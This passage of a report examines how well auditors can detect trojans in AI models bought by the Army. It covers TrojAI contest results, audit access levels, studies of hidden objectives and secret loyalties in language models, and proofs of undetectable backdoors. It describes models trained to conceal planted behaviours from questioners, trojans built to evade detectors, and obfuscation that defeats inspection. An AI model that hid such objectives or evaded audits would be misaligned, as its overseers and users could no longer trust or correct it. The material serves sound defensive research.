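This would be reliable enough for an attacker who wants to discredit the system or get one vehicle past it, but not for one who needs every vehicle to get through.

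An experiment in an earlier round, in 2023, gave a more encouraging result. The models in that round answered questions about a passage of text. Researchers ran every submitted detector on models whose trojans worked poorly, mostly scoring between 0.1 and 0.4, when the official test required more than 0.75. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so unreliable trojans are not always harder to find. Reese and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two rounds, and with so few language models, a few unusual ones could account for much of it. Still, the perfect scores are not a sound estimate of how the detectors would do on a trojan that NIST did not select.

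### Detectors that learned the contest

The teams also tuned their detectors to the contest. In the February 2021 image round, several of one team's early submissions did very well on the models that NIST had released and badly on the hidden ones, because they had memorised features of the examples instead of learning to recognise trojans. Later versions did worse on the released models and better on the hidden ones. The teams do not seem to have exploited repeated submissions, since their results were not noticeably better on the regular test models than on a further set that NIST held in reserve.

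Researchers tested detectors from three image rounds of 2020 and 2021 on models from the other rounds and found that many did well only on the round they were built for. One team's later detectors transferred better. In a wider analysis, detectors still worked when the model design or source dataset changed, but they were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as how many times a model had gone through its data. Adapting detectors from images to text took substantial new work.

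This is a problem for a buyer, because a supplier's model doesn't come from a TrojAI round. The Army could train many clean and trojaned copies of a similar model and tune a detector on those. That is feasible for a small vehicle classifier but very expensive for a large language model. To test how few example models the teams could work with, some later TrojAI rounds released only one clean and one trojaned model. Most teams adapted their methods. One of the more successful approaches was to train several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then look for statistical differences between the students and the suspect model.

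Combining different teams' detectors also reduced error. In the December 2020 image round, researchers fed the outputs of several teams' detectors into one classifier. Its average error, on the measure that penalises confident mistakes, was 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the best classifier built from a single team's detectors. Always answering "50 percent" would score 0.69. Five detectors did almost as well as all 17. An evaluator would therefore do better to use a few detectors from different groups than several versions of one.

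### Natural trojans

Some alarms came from natural trojans, which are weaknesses that models pick up by accident. If most cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a patch of grass can then work like a trigger. Trigger inversion tends to find such weaknesses because it searches for any small change that forces an answer.

The success rates of patches found in clean and trojaned object detectors can overlap considerably. ODSCAN reports that some patches could fool clean detectors more than half the time, while its reconstructions of real triggers were often imperfect and worked only 50 to 70 percent of the time. A patch that works 60 percent of the time could therefore come from either kind of detector. ODSCAN also considers how confident the model is about each altered object, which helps to separate the two.

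Another tool, Ex-Ray, compares the reconstructed trigger with the ordinary differences between two categories. Suppose the trigger makes a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Ex-Ray first looks for a small group of neurons that accounts for the normal difference between the two signs, so that swapping these neurons' activity between pictures of the signs should swap the model's answers. It then checks whether the trigger affects largely the same neurons and, if so, treats the trigger as natural. Adding Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 percent and that of Neural Cleanse by 25 percent. But such a filter might also dismiss a planted trigger that resembles a natural one.

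An alarm over a natural trojan is false if the buyer is testing for tampering. But Reese and colleagues point out that an enemy who discovers a natural trojan could exploit it like a planted one. An Army officer deciding whether to field a targeting model therefore has reason to reject it, or at least have it retrained, whether the trojan is natural or planted. The distinction matters more to a counter-intelligence officer, or to the supplier whose reputation is at stake.

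### What shows up inside a running model

TrojAI's researchers also looked at the internal activity of language models while they ran. They fed 40 models from the April 2024 work, including some that had not qualified for the contest, with text that did or did not contain the trigger. At each layer they recorded h, the list of numbers that the model had computed by the end of the text. They then calculated

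d = (average h when the trojan was active) − (average h otherwise)

A linear probe gives a new input the score d·h, which is high when the model's internal state resembles its state under the trojan.

At the best layer, the probe's average ROC-AUC was 0.998 for trojans whose response always came directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 for trojans whose response could come anywhere later in the text. These figures measure how well the probe separates triggered inputs from others, not trojaned models from clean ones. The signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. A trojan that leaves no obvious mark in the weights can therefore be quite visible in the model's activity when it activates.

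Like Gu and colleagues' comparison of neurons, this requires already having the trigger. If a trigger were discovered later, the Army could use a probe to watch for it in models already in service, but it would need white-box access to those models.

Other members of the programme tried sparse autoencoders, a method that doesn't start from the trigger. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, many of which people can recognise. The researchers trained autoencoders on a clean question-answering model and a trojaned one, with 16,384 features for each layer. They found features for ideas such as quantity and music, but could not establish that any feature belonged to the trojan. They compared only two models, so the result is far from conclusive.

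### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

About half of the models in TrojAI had trojans. The proportion among models that the Army buys is presumably much lower, so a smaller share of a detector's alarms would be correct. A detector that catches 90 percent of trojans and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of clean models would have a ROC-AUC of 0.925 if treated as a yes-or-no test, similar to the leading results in many of the image and text rounds. When half the models have trojans, about 95 percent of its alarms are correct.

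Now suppose that only one model in 1,000 has a trojan (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one). Of 100,000 models, 100 have trojans and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of alarms that are correct is

90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 percent. An evaluator who rejected every flagged model would turn away 55 clean ones for each trojaned one. An alarm on its own is therefore a reason to investigate further, not to accuse a supplier.

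A clean result looks much better. The detector passes 94,905 clean models and misses 10 trojaned ones, so the chance that a model which passes has a trojan is

10 / (10 + 94,905) ≈ 0.000105

or about one in 9,500. The inspection has reduced the risk by a factor of more than nine.

A second detector would reduce the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 24 percent of the models flagged by both would have trojans. However, both detectors would flag only 81 percent of the models with trojans. Their mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because the same natural trojan could set off both.

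All of this assumes that the attacker does not respond to the detector. If the attacker can run the same detector, a trojan that it catches will never reach the buyer. In the extreme case, where every trojaned model passes, the chance that a passing model has a trojan is

100 / (100 + 94,905) ≈ 0.00105

or about one in 950. That is very slightly worse than before the inspection, because the detector has removed some clean models and no trojaned ones.

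Attackers could build on published work. NIST published its training models, and some teams published their software. Researchers in the programme also built GRASP, a method for producing trojans that escape gradient-based trigger inversion, to show that such trojans were possible. A buyer can make adaptation harder by keeping its detectors and test models secret, as NIST did with its hidden models, so that an attacker might have to guess which methods the buyer uses. But the 90 percent figure would still be unreliable, because it comes from trojans that the buyer's own side invented.

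### The programme's verdict

Reese and colleagues conclude that organisations can reduce the threat but should not rely on any single safeguard. They recommend that a dedicated red team or certification body test models before critical use, and that organisations choose data carefully, check provenance, filter inputs and monitor continuously. Finding a trojan does not solve the buyer's problem, because TrojAI found no way to be certain that a trojan has been removed.

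They are most pessimistic about large language models, which they call a "security crisis". In their view, the number of possible inputs and the use of abstract ideas or conversational context as triggers make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The four perfect scores are compatible with this view because the April 2024 round contained 12 test models with fixed triggers, fixed responses and trojans that almost always worked. BAIT shows that detection can be practical under those conditions, but their verdict concerns trojans that do not meet them.

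Reese and colleagues also list models with more than seven billion weights among the areas that the programme's evaluations did not cover, although a few of the models NIST trained had as many as nine billion. Models have since grown to tens and hundreds of billions of weights, and the researchers write that this growth is outpacing the development of defences.

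## What evaluators find in language models at each level of access

TrojAI gave its teams the full weights of each model. A buyer of a commercial language model may get much less, such as an account for sending it questions, or may get something those teams usually lacked, such as the original model that the supplier adapted. Since 2024, researchers have tested language models with different amounts of access, so we can roughly compare what they found at each level.

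### The levels of access

| Access to | What an evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Text outputs | Run test sets, question the model, try prompts that might set off a trojan |
| Output probabilities | See which words the model nearly chose, and use them to guide a search |
| Internal activations | Look for signs of a trojan in the numbers the model computes while it runs |
| Full weights | Calculate gradients, analyse the weights themselves, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities |
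| A reference model or earlier checkpoint | Isolate what the supplier, or an attacker, changed |
| Training data | Search for poisoned examples |
| The developer's documents and staff | Learn how the developer built and tested the model, and ask about anything odd |

The levels are only roughly in order of increasing access, because a supplier could hand over its training data and keep the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the internals, such as output probabilities, and "outside-the-box" for data, documents and the developer's own test results. It also describes "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors cannot copy a model's weights but can, according to the paper, run every analysis that full white-box access allows.

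### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues made the first full case that outside auditors need more than text outputs. As far as was publicly known at the start of 2024, auditors of leading commercial systems had little more than text outputs and short summaries called model cards. Some companies wanted to keep it that way. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

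Casper and colleagues argue that black-box auditors cannot try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. They list trojans, adversarial inputs and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) among the failures that such audits do not find reliably. Auditors who see only outputs also cannot separate a model from the filters around it. If a supplier had put a filter in front of a faulty model, the Army would be testing the filter rather than the model. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

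Auditors with access to a model's weights can run stronger searches, study the mechanism behind a bad output and retrain the model to expose dormant abilities. Access to data and documents lets them trace a fault to its source and choose better tests. Casper and colleagues conclude that every audit report should state what access the auditors had, and that anyone who wants closer scrutiny should give auditors more access.

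*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on what black-box access can do. Outputs are concrete evidence about the actual system, the same tests work on any type of model, and the supplier runs less risk than with stronger access. But the paper calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more, so it hardly contradicts Casper and colleagues. The disagreement that matters to a buyer is over how many more faults an evaluator finds with each further kind of access, and how many false alarms come with them.

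### Questioning the model

Lamerton and Roger tested questioning alone on their three Qwen models, which encourage certain users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician. The auditor used five techniques: asking the model directly about hidden loyalties, writing the opening words of its answer, writing the opening of a supposedly private planning note, giving it raw text to continue, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. The researchers ran ten prompts for each technique, three times each.

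Auditors found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, or when they knew which kind of user triggered the behaviour but not whom it benefited. Thirty failures with one technique are compatible with a true success rate of almost 10 percent, but all 45 sets of thirty attempts failed. Auditors who knew the name of the politician who benefited did a little better. Their best technique worked 17 percent of the time on one model, but more than half of the combinations of technique and model still found nothing.

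The Army would often be in roughly that last position. It can list the states that might want to corrupt its models, but it does not know what would activate the behaviour.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model holds improvised conversations with another. When Petri had both the name and the activating condition, people reading the transcripts saw the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of audits. But the smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its audits before any loyalty was trained into it. An auditor without a clean model for comparison could easily have accused the wrong supplier.

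One remedy is to try many possible beneficiaries and conditions and see whether one combination stands out. With 50 names, 100 conditions (both invented numbers) and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take

50 × 100 × 20 = 100,000 conversations

and somebody, or some other model, would have to judge them all.

Text outputs are more useful for detecting a trojan once it is active. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) studied language models that sort texts into categories and give a short reason for each decision. A typical trojan changes the category to one that the text doesn't support. Liu and Zou therefore measured how much each reason drew on the text, mainly by counting shared words, and held back any decision whose reason drew on it unusually little.

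One test of a check that holds back suspicious texts used four kinds of trojan, planted in two models of about seven billion weights, for five sorting tasks. The auditor had 256 clean examples and no information about the trigger or the category the attacker wanted. Without the check, the trojans worked on at least 98.7 percent of triggered texts. With it, fewer than 2 percent got through in four of the five tasks, and the check never held back more than 3.7 percent of clean texts. It did worse on the fifth task, sorting news by topic, where one trojan in one model still succeeded half the time.

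These attackers had not tried to fake the reasons. When Liu and Zou also trained a news-sorting model to give plausible reasons for its wrong answers, 69 to 92 percent of the attacks got past the check, even when it was strict enough to hold back 10 percent of clean texts. A more elaborate check, which asked the model to quote its evidence and then tested the quotations, reduced this to 46 to 63 percent.

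A unit that uses a model to sort messages could run the simple check while the model is in use, without access to the weights. The check would not help the Army decide whether to field the model, because there is nothing to detect until an enemy uses the trigger.

### Looking inside without a reference model

Evaluators can learn somewhat more from output probabilities than from text alone, as BAIT showed for trojans with a fixed response. Internal activations have so far been most useful to evaluators who know what they are looking for. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes trojans that make models with one and eight billion weights switch from English to French or German. The researchers, who already had the triggers, used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some features that responded to a trigger did not control the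 language switch, so blocking them would not have disabled the trojan.

In earlier work, simple linear probes detected trojans in language models, and Lamerton and Roger cite this as a reason to expect more from white-box methods than from their own audits. They add that nobody knows whether such probes would work on a model trained to resist detection.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave the evaluator each model's full weights but no training data or reference model. The evaluator knew which behaviour to look for, but not whether the model had a trojan. The researchers trained roughly 800 trojaned models, ranging from one billion to 70 billion weights. Some trojans stopped a model from refusing harmful requests or made it label dangerous messages as safe. Others made its answers hostile, either in general or only about one person.

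Three of the methods the researchers tried used gradients to search for the planted trigger, but they found jailbreaks instead. The researchers had more success with a cruder method. They added about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often each produced the bad behaviour. This takes about 3.6 million responses per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and trojan, and in the top three in 17.

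Those figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. Hughes and colleagues included the planted trigger in the list of candidates and tried every candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared in training. A real evaluator could test every single token in a vocabulary with several times the computation, but a three-token phrase would again leave 10^15 possibilities, too many for ordinary testing. The method also needs only the model's outputs, so its success is not a reason to give evaluators the weights.

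The weights were more useful for deciding whether a suspicious token was a planted trigger. In one model that labelled messages as safe or dangerous, 97 percent of random tokens changed the label, so a high score there meant very little. Hughes and colleagues took a measure B of how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusing a request (or towards whichever behaviour was at issue). They then calculated how B reacts when the weights θ and the input x change together:

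M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

The size of M, written σ, is large when the refusal mechanism is at work. For each candidate c they compared σ with and without c in the prompt:

ρ(c) = σ(with c) / σ(without c)

A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, so it lowers ρ more than most jailbreaks do. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.8 removed most of the false ones and kept nearly all of the planted triggers.

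Some trojans were also less precise than their makers intended. A trojan trained on various phrases for Joe Biden also responded to phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97 percent of the time in one model. This makes it easier for testers to find, because more inputs trigger it. The trojan that turned a model against one person is harder to find, because it has no special trigger word and an evaluator has to suspect already that this person is the target. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model recognising its situation, and their collection contains no triggers of that kind.

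### What a model remembers of its training

Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used a different method in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Language models memorise some of their training text, which can include poisoned examples. The scanner has the suspect model generate text without asking it a question, which may reproduce some of those examples. It then reconstructs the trigger from these fragments, the model's output probabilities and its attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier words influence the next one. An evaluator could therefore see some of the poisoned data even if the supplier disclosed none.

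Hughes and colleagues point out that the scanner assumes one fixed trigger phrase at the start of every prompt and does not extend to triggers that are spread through the text or change position. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports results for a looser trigger, a user who writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the trojan. It asked for the title of the fourth book, which would not have set the trojan off.

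Letting models write freely has also worked poorly for finding fixed triggers. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) drew 2,000 samples from each of several trojaned models and ranked 72,558 words and word fragments by how much more often they appeared in these samples than in the original model's. The highest-ranked trigger, a fixed string at the start of the prompt, came 2,950th. However, they tested only this step, and the complete scanner also uses other evidence.

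### Comparing a model with its original

Two papers from November 2026 deal with an easier problem, in which the evaluator has both the suspect model and the base model that the supplier adapted. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, asked whether a language model could find a trojan in the difference between the two. A script subtracts one set of weights from the other and works out what the change adds to the model's internal state. If u is one such addition, the script calculates

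s = E u

where E has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores in s are the ones that the change affects most. The script prints the most notable on a single page, along with how often ordinary clean updates produce the same result.

The trojan in the main experiment made a small code-writing model, Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, send web requests to the wrong address. A row on one page showed that the update favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", the ending of every address in the sample tasks. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, read each page and a short brief on what the supplier was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 trojaned updates, describing the change correctly in all 40, and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2 percent). When the brief said that the new addresses were intended, it flagged only one of the 47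 trojaned updates.

The method did less well outside the case Bulut designed it for. It found 6 of 15 trojans that added a request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. It found 2 of 16 when another language model invented new kinds of harmful change. A simple script reading the same page was almost as accurate as GPT-6 Astra, and the difference could have been due to chance.

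Bulut also had GPT-6 Astra read a different page, which compared the output probabilities of the two models on six ordinary tasks without the trigger. This worked better, especially for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a supplier trains and adds to a model:

| Updates flagged | From the weights | From output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned, all layers retrained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
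| Clean, all layers retrained | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Trojaned adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The trojan had slightly raised the probability of the wrong address even on prompts without the trigger. The increase was too small to change the answer, but it was noticeable in a comparison with the original model.

Bulut's attacker did not know about either method, but Petrowitsch and colleagues studied attackers who do. They planted five trojans in a model with four billion weights, one of them in two ways, and made a second version of each that was meant to leave no trace in ordinary outputs, which gave 12 models in total. Their detection methods produce a ranked list of words instead of a verdict, so they scored each one by how high it ranked a word that describes the trojan's behaviour. The best method that compares weights put such a word in the top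 ten for 11 of the 12 models.

One trojan made the model talk about whales. Comparing outputs ranked a whale word first for the plain version of the trojan and 8,582nd for the evasive version, while comparing weights ranked it first for both. The researchers then built two more versions to evade the weight comparison. That comparison ranked a whale word 101st for one and 261st for the other, but the output comparison again ranked one first. Evaluators should therefore use both comparisons, although the paper does not rule out a trojan that evades both.

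A high ranking also doesn't prove that a model contains a trojan. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One trojan stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and its control produced the same telltale words just as prominently. The comparison had detected retraining on refusals, which an honest supplier might well do. A real auditor would also not know in advance which word to look for.

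### When the buyer never gets the base model

An earlier trial that Bulut describes shows how much the comparison contributes. Given a trojaned and a clean version of the same update, a leading language model picked the trojaned one in 17 of 17 pairs. When it judged each model alone, it flagged 2 of 17. It often detected the changed output but did not classify it as a trojan without finding the trigger.

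Evaluators can sometimes detect a trojan by examining a single model. Bulut cites work by Zeng and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 inspected the weights of individual models and ran them. The models had between 8 and 31 billion weights, and 114 of them contained a trojan planted by editing a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 percent of these and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 percent. Of the 103 unedited models, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. But GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so it would hardly ever have told a buyer that a clean model was clean.

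If a supplier built its model from scratch, the Army has no public original to subtract from it and would need the contract to provide for an earlier checkpoint. Without one, the Army can still use the version already in service as the reference for each update. This could reveal a trojan that arrives with the update, but not one that was already in the first delivery.

Bulut's results also suggest that the Army could request less from a supplier. The output comparison needs only the probabilities that two models assign to a few sample answers, which the supplier could provide without releasing either model's weights. The Army would then have to trust that the probabilities came from the right models.

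### Adding the training data

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known test of how access affects what evaluators find. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked separate teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. The teams with the weights and training data found it, but the team with only black-box access did not. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while direct questioning under realistic conditions never did.

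This is good evidence for the Army's original demand, but it comes from one model and a few teams. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success does not show which of the two a buyer should insist on.

Lamerton and Roger tested what an evaluator could find with only the training data. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 random conversations from the training set of a model secretly loyal to a politician and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. When an eighth of the training data was poisoned, seven conversations got the top rating, and five of those were poisoned. When about 3 percent of the data was poisoned, three got the top rating, and one of those was poisoned. That would be enough to start an investigation, whereas questioning the finished models without the politician's name had turned up nothing.

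Random samples work only while poison is fairly common. In the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, about one document in 620,000 was poisoned. A sample of 100 documents would include one of those with a probability of

100 / 620,000 ≈ 0.00016

or about one in 6,200. The evaluator would need to screen the whole dataset, with all the false alarms that this brings.

### Whether white-box tools beat good questions

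Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of auditing tools in *AuditBench*, and their results suggest that more access does not always mean more detection. They trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models, and also trained the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked.

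The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent. It knew that each model had a planted behaviour and could offer ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. They ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools. These are the average success rates:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text completion with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
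| Chat, plus letting the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, though they require more than a chat window because the supplier has to let the evaluator bypass the usual conversation format. Without the helper model to supply varied prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for the easiest group of models, but made little or no difference for models that had learned their behaviour from sample conversations.

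Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence that the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then failed to use. It called the tool too rarely, could not separate the useful results from the noise, or did not turn them into a correct guess. The limit in those cases was the investigator, a small model from 2025. GPT-6 Astra flagged edited models in 2026, which suggests that stronger investigators may find more in the weights, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

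AuditBench also makes questioning look more effective than it would be against trojans. Several of its planted behaviours, including flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary answers, and the investigator found those reliably just by chatting, but a trojan that waits for a rare trigger would not show up this way. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would raise a false alarm on a clean one. An investigator who always has ten guesses and never sees a clean model has an easier job than an Army evaluator, who must be able to conclude that a model is clean.

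### From test models to an enemy's trojan

White-box access was most useful when the evaluator also had another model to compare against or a candidate trigger to check. On its own, it helped only slightly in AuditBench, mainly on the easiest models, and the main limits on performance were the tools and the investigator. In Lamerton and Roger's audits, the auditors were limited by not knowing what to look for, since even a perfect questioner would have had to think of the right politician and the right kind of user.

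Getting the weights still has a practical advantage. Detection tools are improving quickly, and an army that holds a model's weights can run newer tools on a model it has already fielded. An army that has only an account with the supplier can test the model with better prompts later, but only while the supplier keeps that version available.

A hostile state's trojan in a frontier model would probably account for a much smaller part of the training than the planted faults did. Poisoned examples made up 4 to 22 percent of the fine-tuning data in Bulut's main experiment and 20 to 50 percent in that of Petrowitsch and colleagues, who warn that the other changes in a large, legitimate update might hide a trojan. The state would also have read the same papers as the evaluators, and wherever researchers let the attacker prepare for a particular method, that method performed much worse.

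The effect of model size is harder to judge. TrojAI's researchers found that trojans are harder to find in larger models. Lamerton and Roger saw no clear difference between models of 1.5 and 32 billion weights. In a small follow-up by Bulut, the trojan's mark on the weights stood out about twice as clearly in a model of one billion weights as in one of 270 million. None of these models is close in size to the largest commercial ones.

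A state may need far more poisoned data to plant a subtle, flexible trojan than a simple one. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 900 examples to train a model to give a fixed response to a fixed trigger, but about 60,000 conversations to train a secret loyalty, which was less reliable. Evaluators are least able to find subtle, flexible trojans in a finished model, but the larger amount of poisoned data would give anyone who can inspect the training data a better chance of finding it. A well-funded attacker with better examples might need less.

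## Proofs that some trojans cannot be found, and the attempts to remove them unseen

Better detectors will not be able to find every trojan. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for at least some kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can plant a trojan that no practical inspection will reveal, even if the buyer receives every weight and every training example.

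### What "undetectable" means in the proofs

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few details of any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The trigger is therefore a small alteration that the key-holder works out for each input, rather than a fixed phrase or sticker.

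The bank's inspector is what cryptographers call a distinguisher, an efficient procedure D that receives a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model trojaned and 0 if not. ("Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.) What matters is how differently D treats the two kinds of model:

| Pr[D(trojaned model) = 1] − Pr[D(clean model) = 1] |

Trojaned and clean models are computationally indistinguishable if this gap is negligible for every efficient distinguisher D. The gap is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the secret key's length as the key gets longer. D can have black-box or white-box access.

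The definition covers every efficient procedure, including those that nobody has invented yet. TrojAI's contests could show only that particular detectors missed particular trojans. The consequence for a buyer is also worse than a poor detector. Suppose that a share p of models have trojans and that D raises an alarm on the same share a of trojaned and clean models. The chance that a model which passes has a trojan is

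p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − a)] = p

which is what it was before the inspection.

### Why queries cannot find a signature

The result covers every kind of model when evaluators have only black-box access, and it relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce a valid signature in a reasonable time without the secret key.

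Suppose the trojan responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature. To find such an input, an evaluator would have to forge a signature, which the scheme is designed to prevent. The trojaned model and the clean one therefore give the same answer to every query the evaluator can practically make. A red team can sometimes guess which markings an enemy would use, but it can't guess a signature. A random guess at a 256-bit string, for instance, succeeds about once in 10^77 tries.

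The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on their existence. The trojan is also "non-replicable", meaning that someone who captures many triggered inputs cannot make a new one.

This result is a good argument for white-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, although they think some versions might be hard to spot. An evaluator who found the check could not set off the trojan but could still reject the model.

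### Why the weights may not be enough

The white-box theorem is much narrower. Its main case is a method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has a single hidden layer, and its answer to an input x is the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training never changes them. It sets only the final weights wᵢ.

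The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the source of the random numbers. The doctored numbers look like draws from a bell curve, but they contain a pattern that the key-holder can exploit. A supplier could truthfully fill in a bill of materials for this model, and an auditor could repeat the training from the recorded random numbers and get exactly the same weights.

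The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find an unusually short step between two points. Cryptographers rely on the same assumption to build encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that any efficient distinguisher for their trojan could be used to solve these lattice problems efficiently. They proved a similar result for another simple network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

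The trojan is less useful to its owner than the theorem might suggest. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper did not check whether outsiders could do equally well without the key. For the lattice-based trojan, outsiders can find more effective adversarial examples by ordinary methods, so a buyer would face as much risk from them as from the supplier.

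Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result without this weakness for networks with many layers. The network must begin with a frozen layer of random numbers that compresses n inputs into m values, and later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The trainer can then alter any input so that the model treats the new version as nearly identical to the original, although the two should give clearly different outputs. This could cause a missed detection or a false alarm. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find such a pair. Even with unlimited computing power, a test could distinguish trojaned models from clean ones with an advantage of only about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so stronger compression makes the trojan harder to detect.

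Honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them. The dishonest trainer's network has practically the same weaknesses. The only real difference is that the trainer knows where one of them is, and that knowledge is not in the weights.

### From theorem to working code

In September 2026, researchers from Old Dominion University and a National Security Agency laboratory reported that they had built the lattice-based trojan using only Python and two standard numerical libraries (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026, *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*). In their first configuration, the trojaned model was right on 68.8 percent of ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4 percent for a clean model. The secret key changed the trojaned model's answer on 87 percent of inputs, while a random fake key changed it on 49 percent,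 about what chance would give. In a later configuration, the real key changed the answer on more than 99 percent of inputs.

Three statistical tests on the weights and three on behaviour found no significant difference between the trojaned models and a clean one. Detection became no easier when the researchers varied the network's size and structure across ten settings. They also ran the tests on two clean models and again found no difference, which shows that the tests do not raise false alarms, but not that they would catch a badly hidden trojan.

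So a competent programmer can build the trojan without special cryptographic software. But the trojan may be detectable in models this small. They had at most 128 inputs, whereas a colour picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000. Lattice problems are assumed to become hard as they grow, but small ones can be easy, just as small numbers are easy to factor. Collins and colleagues did not test whether their models were large enough for the assumption to hold, or whether an investigator who adapted each query to the previous answer would do better.

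They did notice a way to catch the trojan in use. Its owner applies the same alteration every time, so a buyer who keeps logs might see the same offset in otherwise unrelated inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues had already acknowledged that anyone who learns the alteration from one triggered input can reuse it on others.

### Results for language models

Two results from 2024 extend the theory to language models. In one, Andis Draguns and colleagues built trojans into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind these models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) classifies the property they claim as "unelicitability", meaning that even an evaluator who has the weights cannot activate the trojan.

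Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, proved that a backdoor can be made white-box undetectable with any training method if the developer obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can work out how. Their result for language models also needs an assumption about hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. They call the constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the required form of obfuscation as far from practical.

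The assumption about obfuscation is still relevant to procurement. Kalavasis and colleagues justify it by developers' wish to protect their intellectual property and training data, and suppliers raised much the same worry about the Army's bill of materials. As a compromise, a supplier could give the Army the weights of an obfuscated model and keep its secrets, but if the obfuscation were strong enough, this white-box access would not help the Army find a trojan.

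### How far the proofs reach

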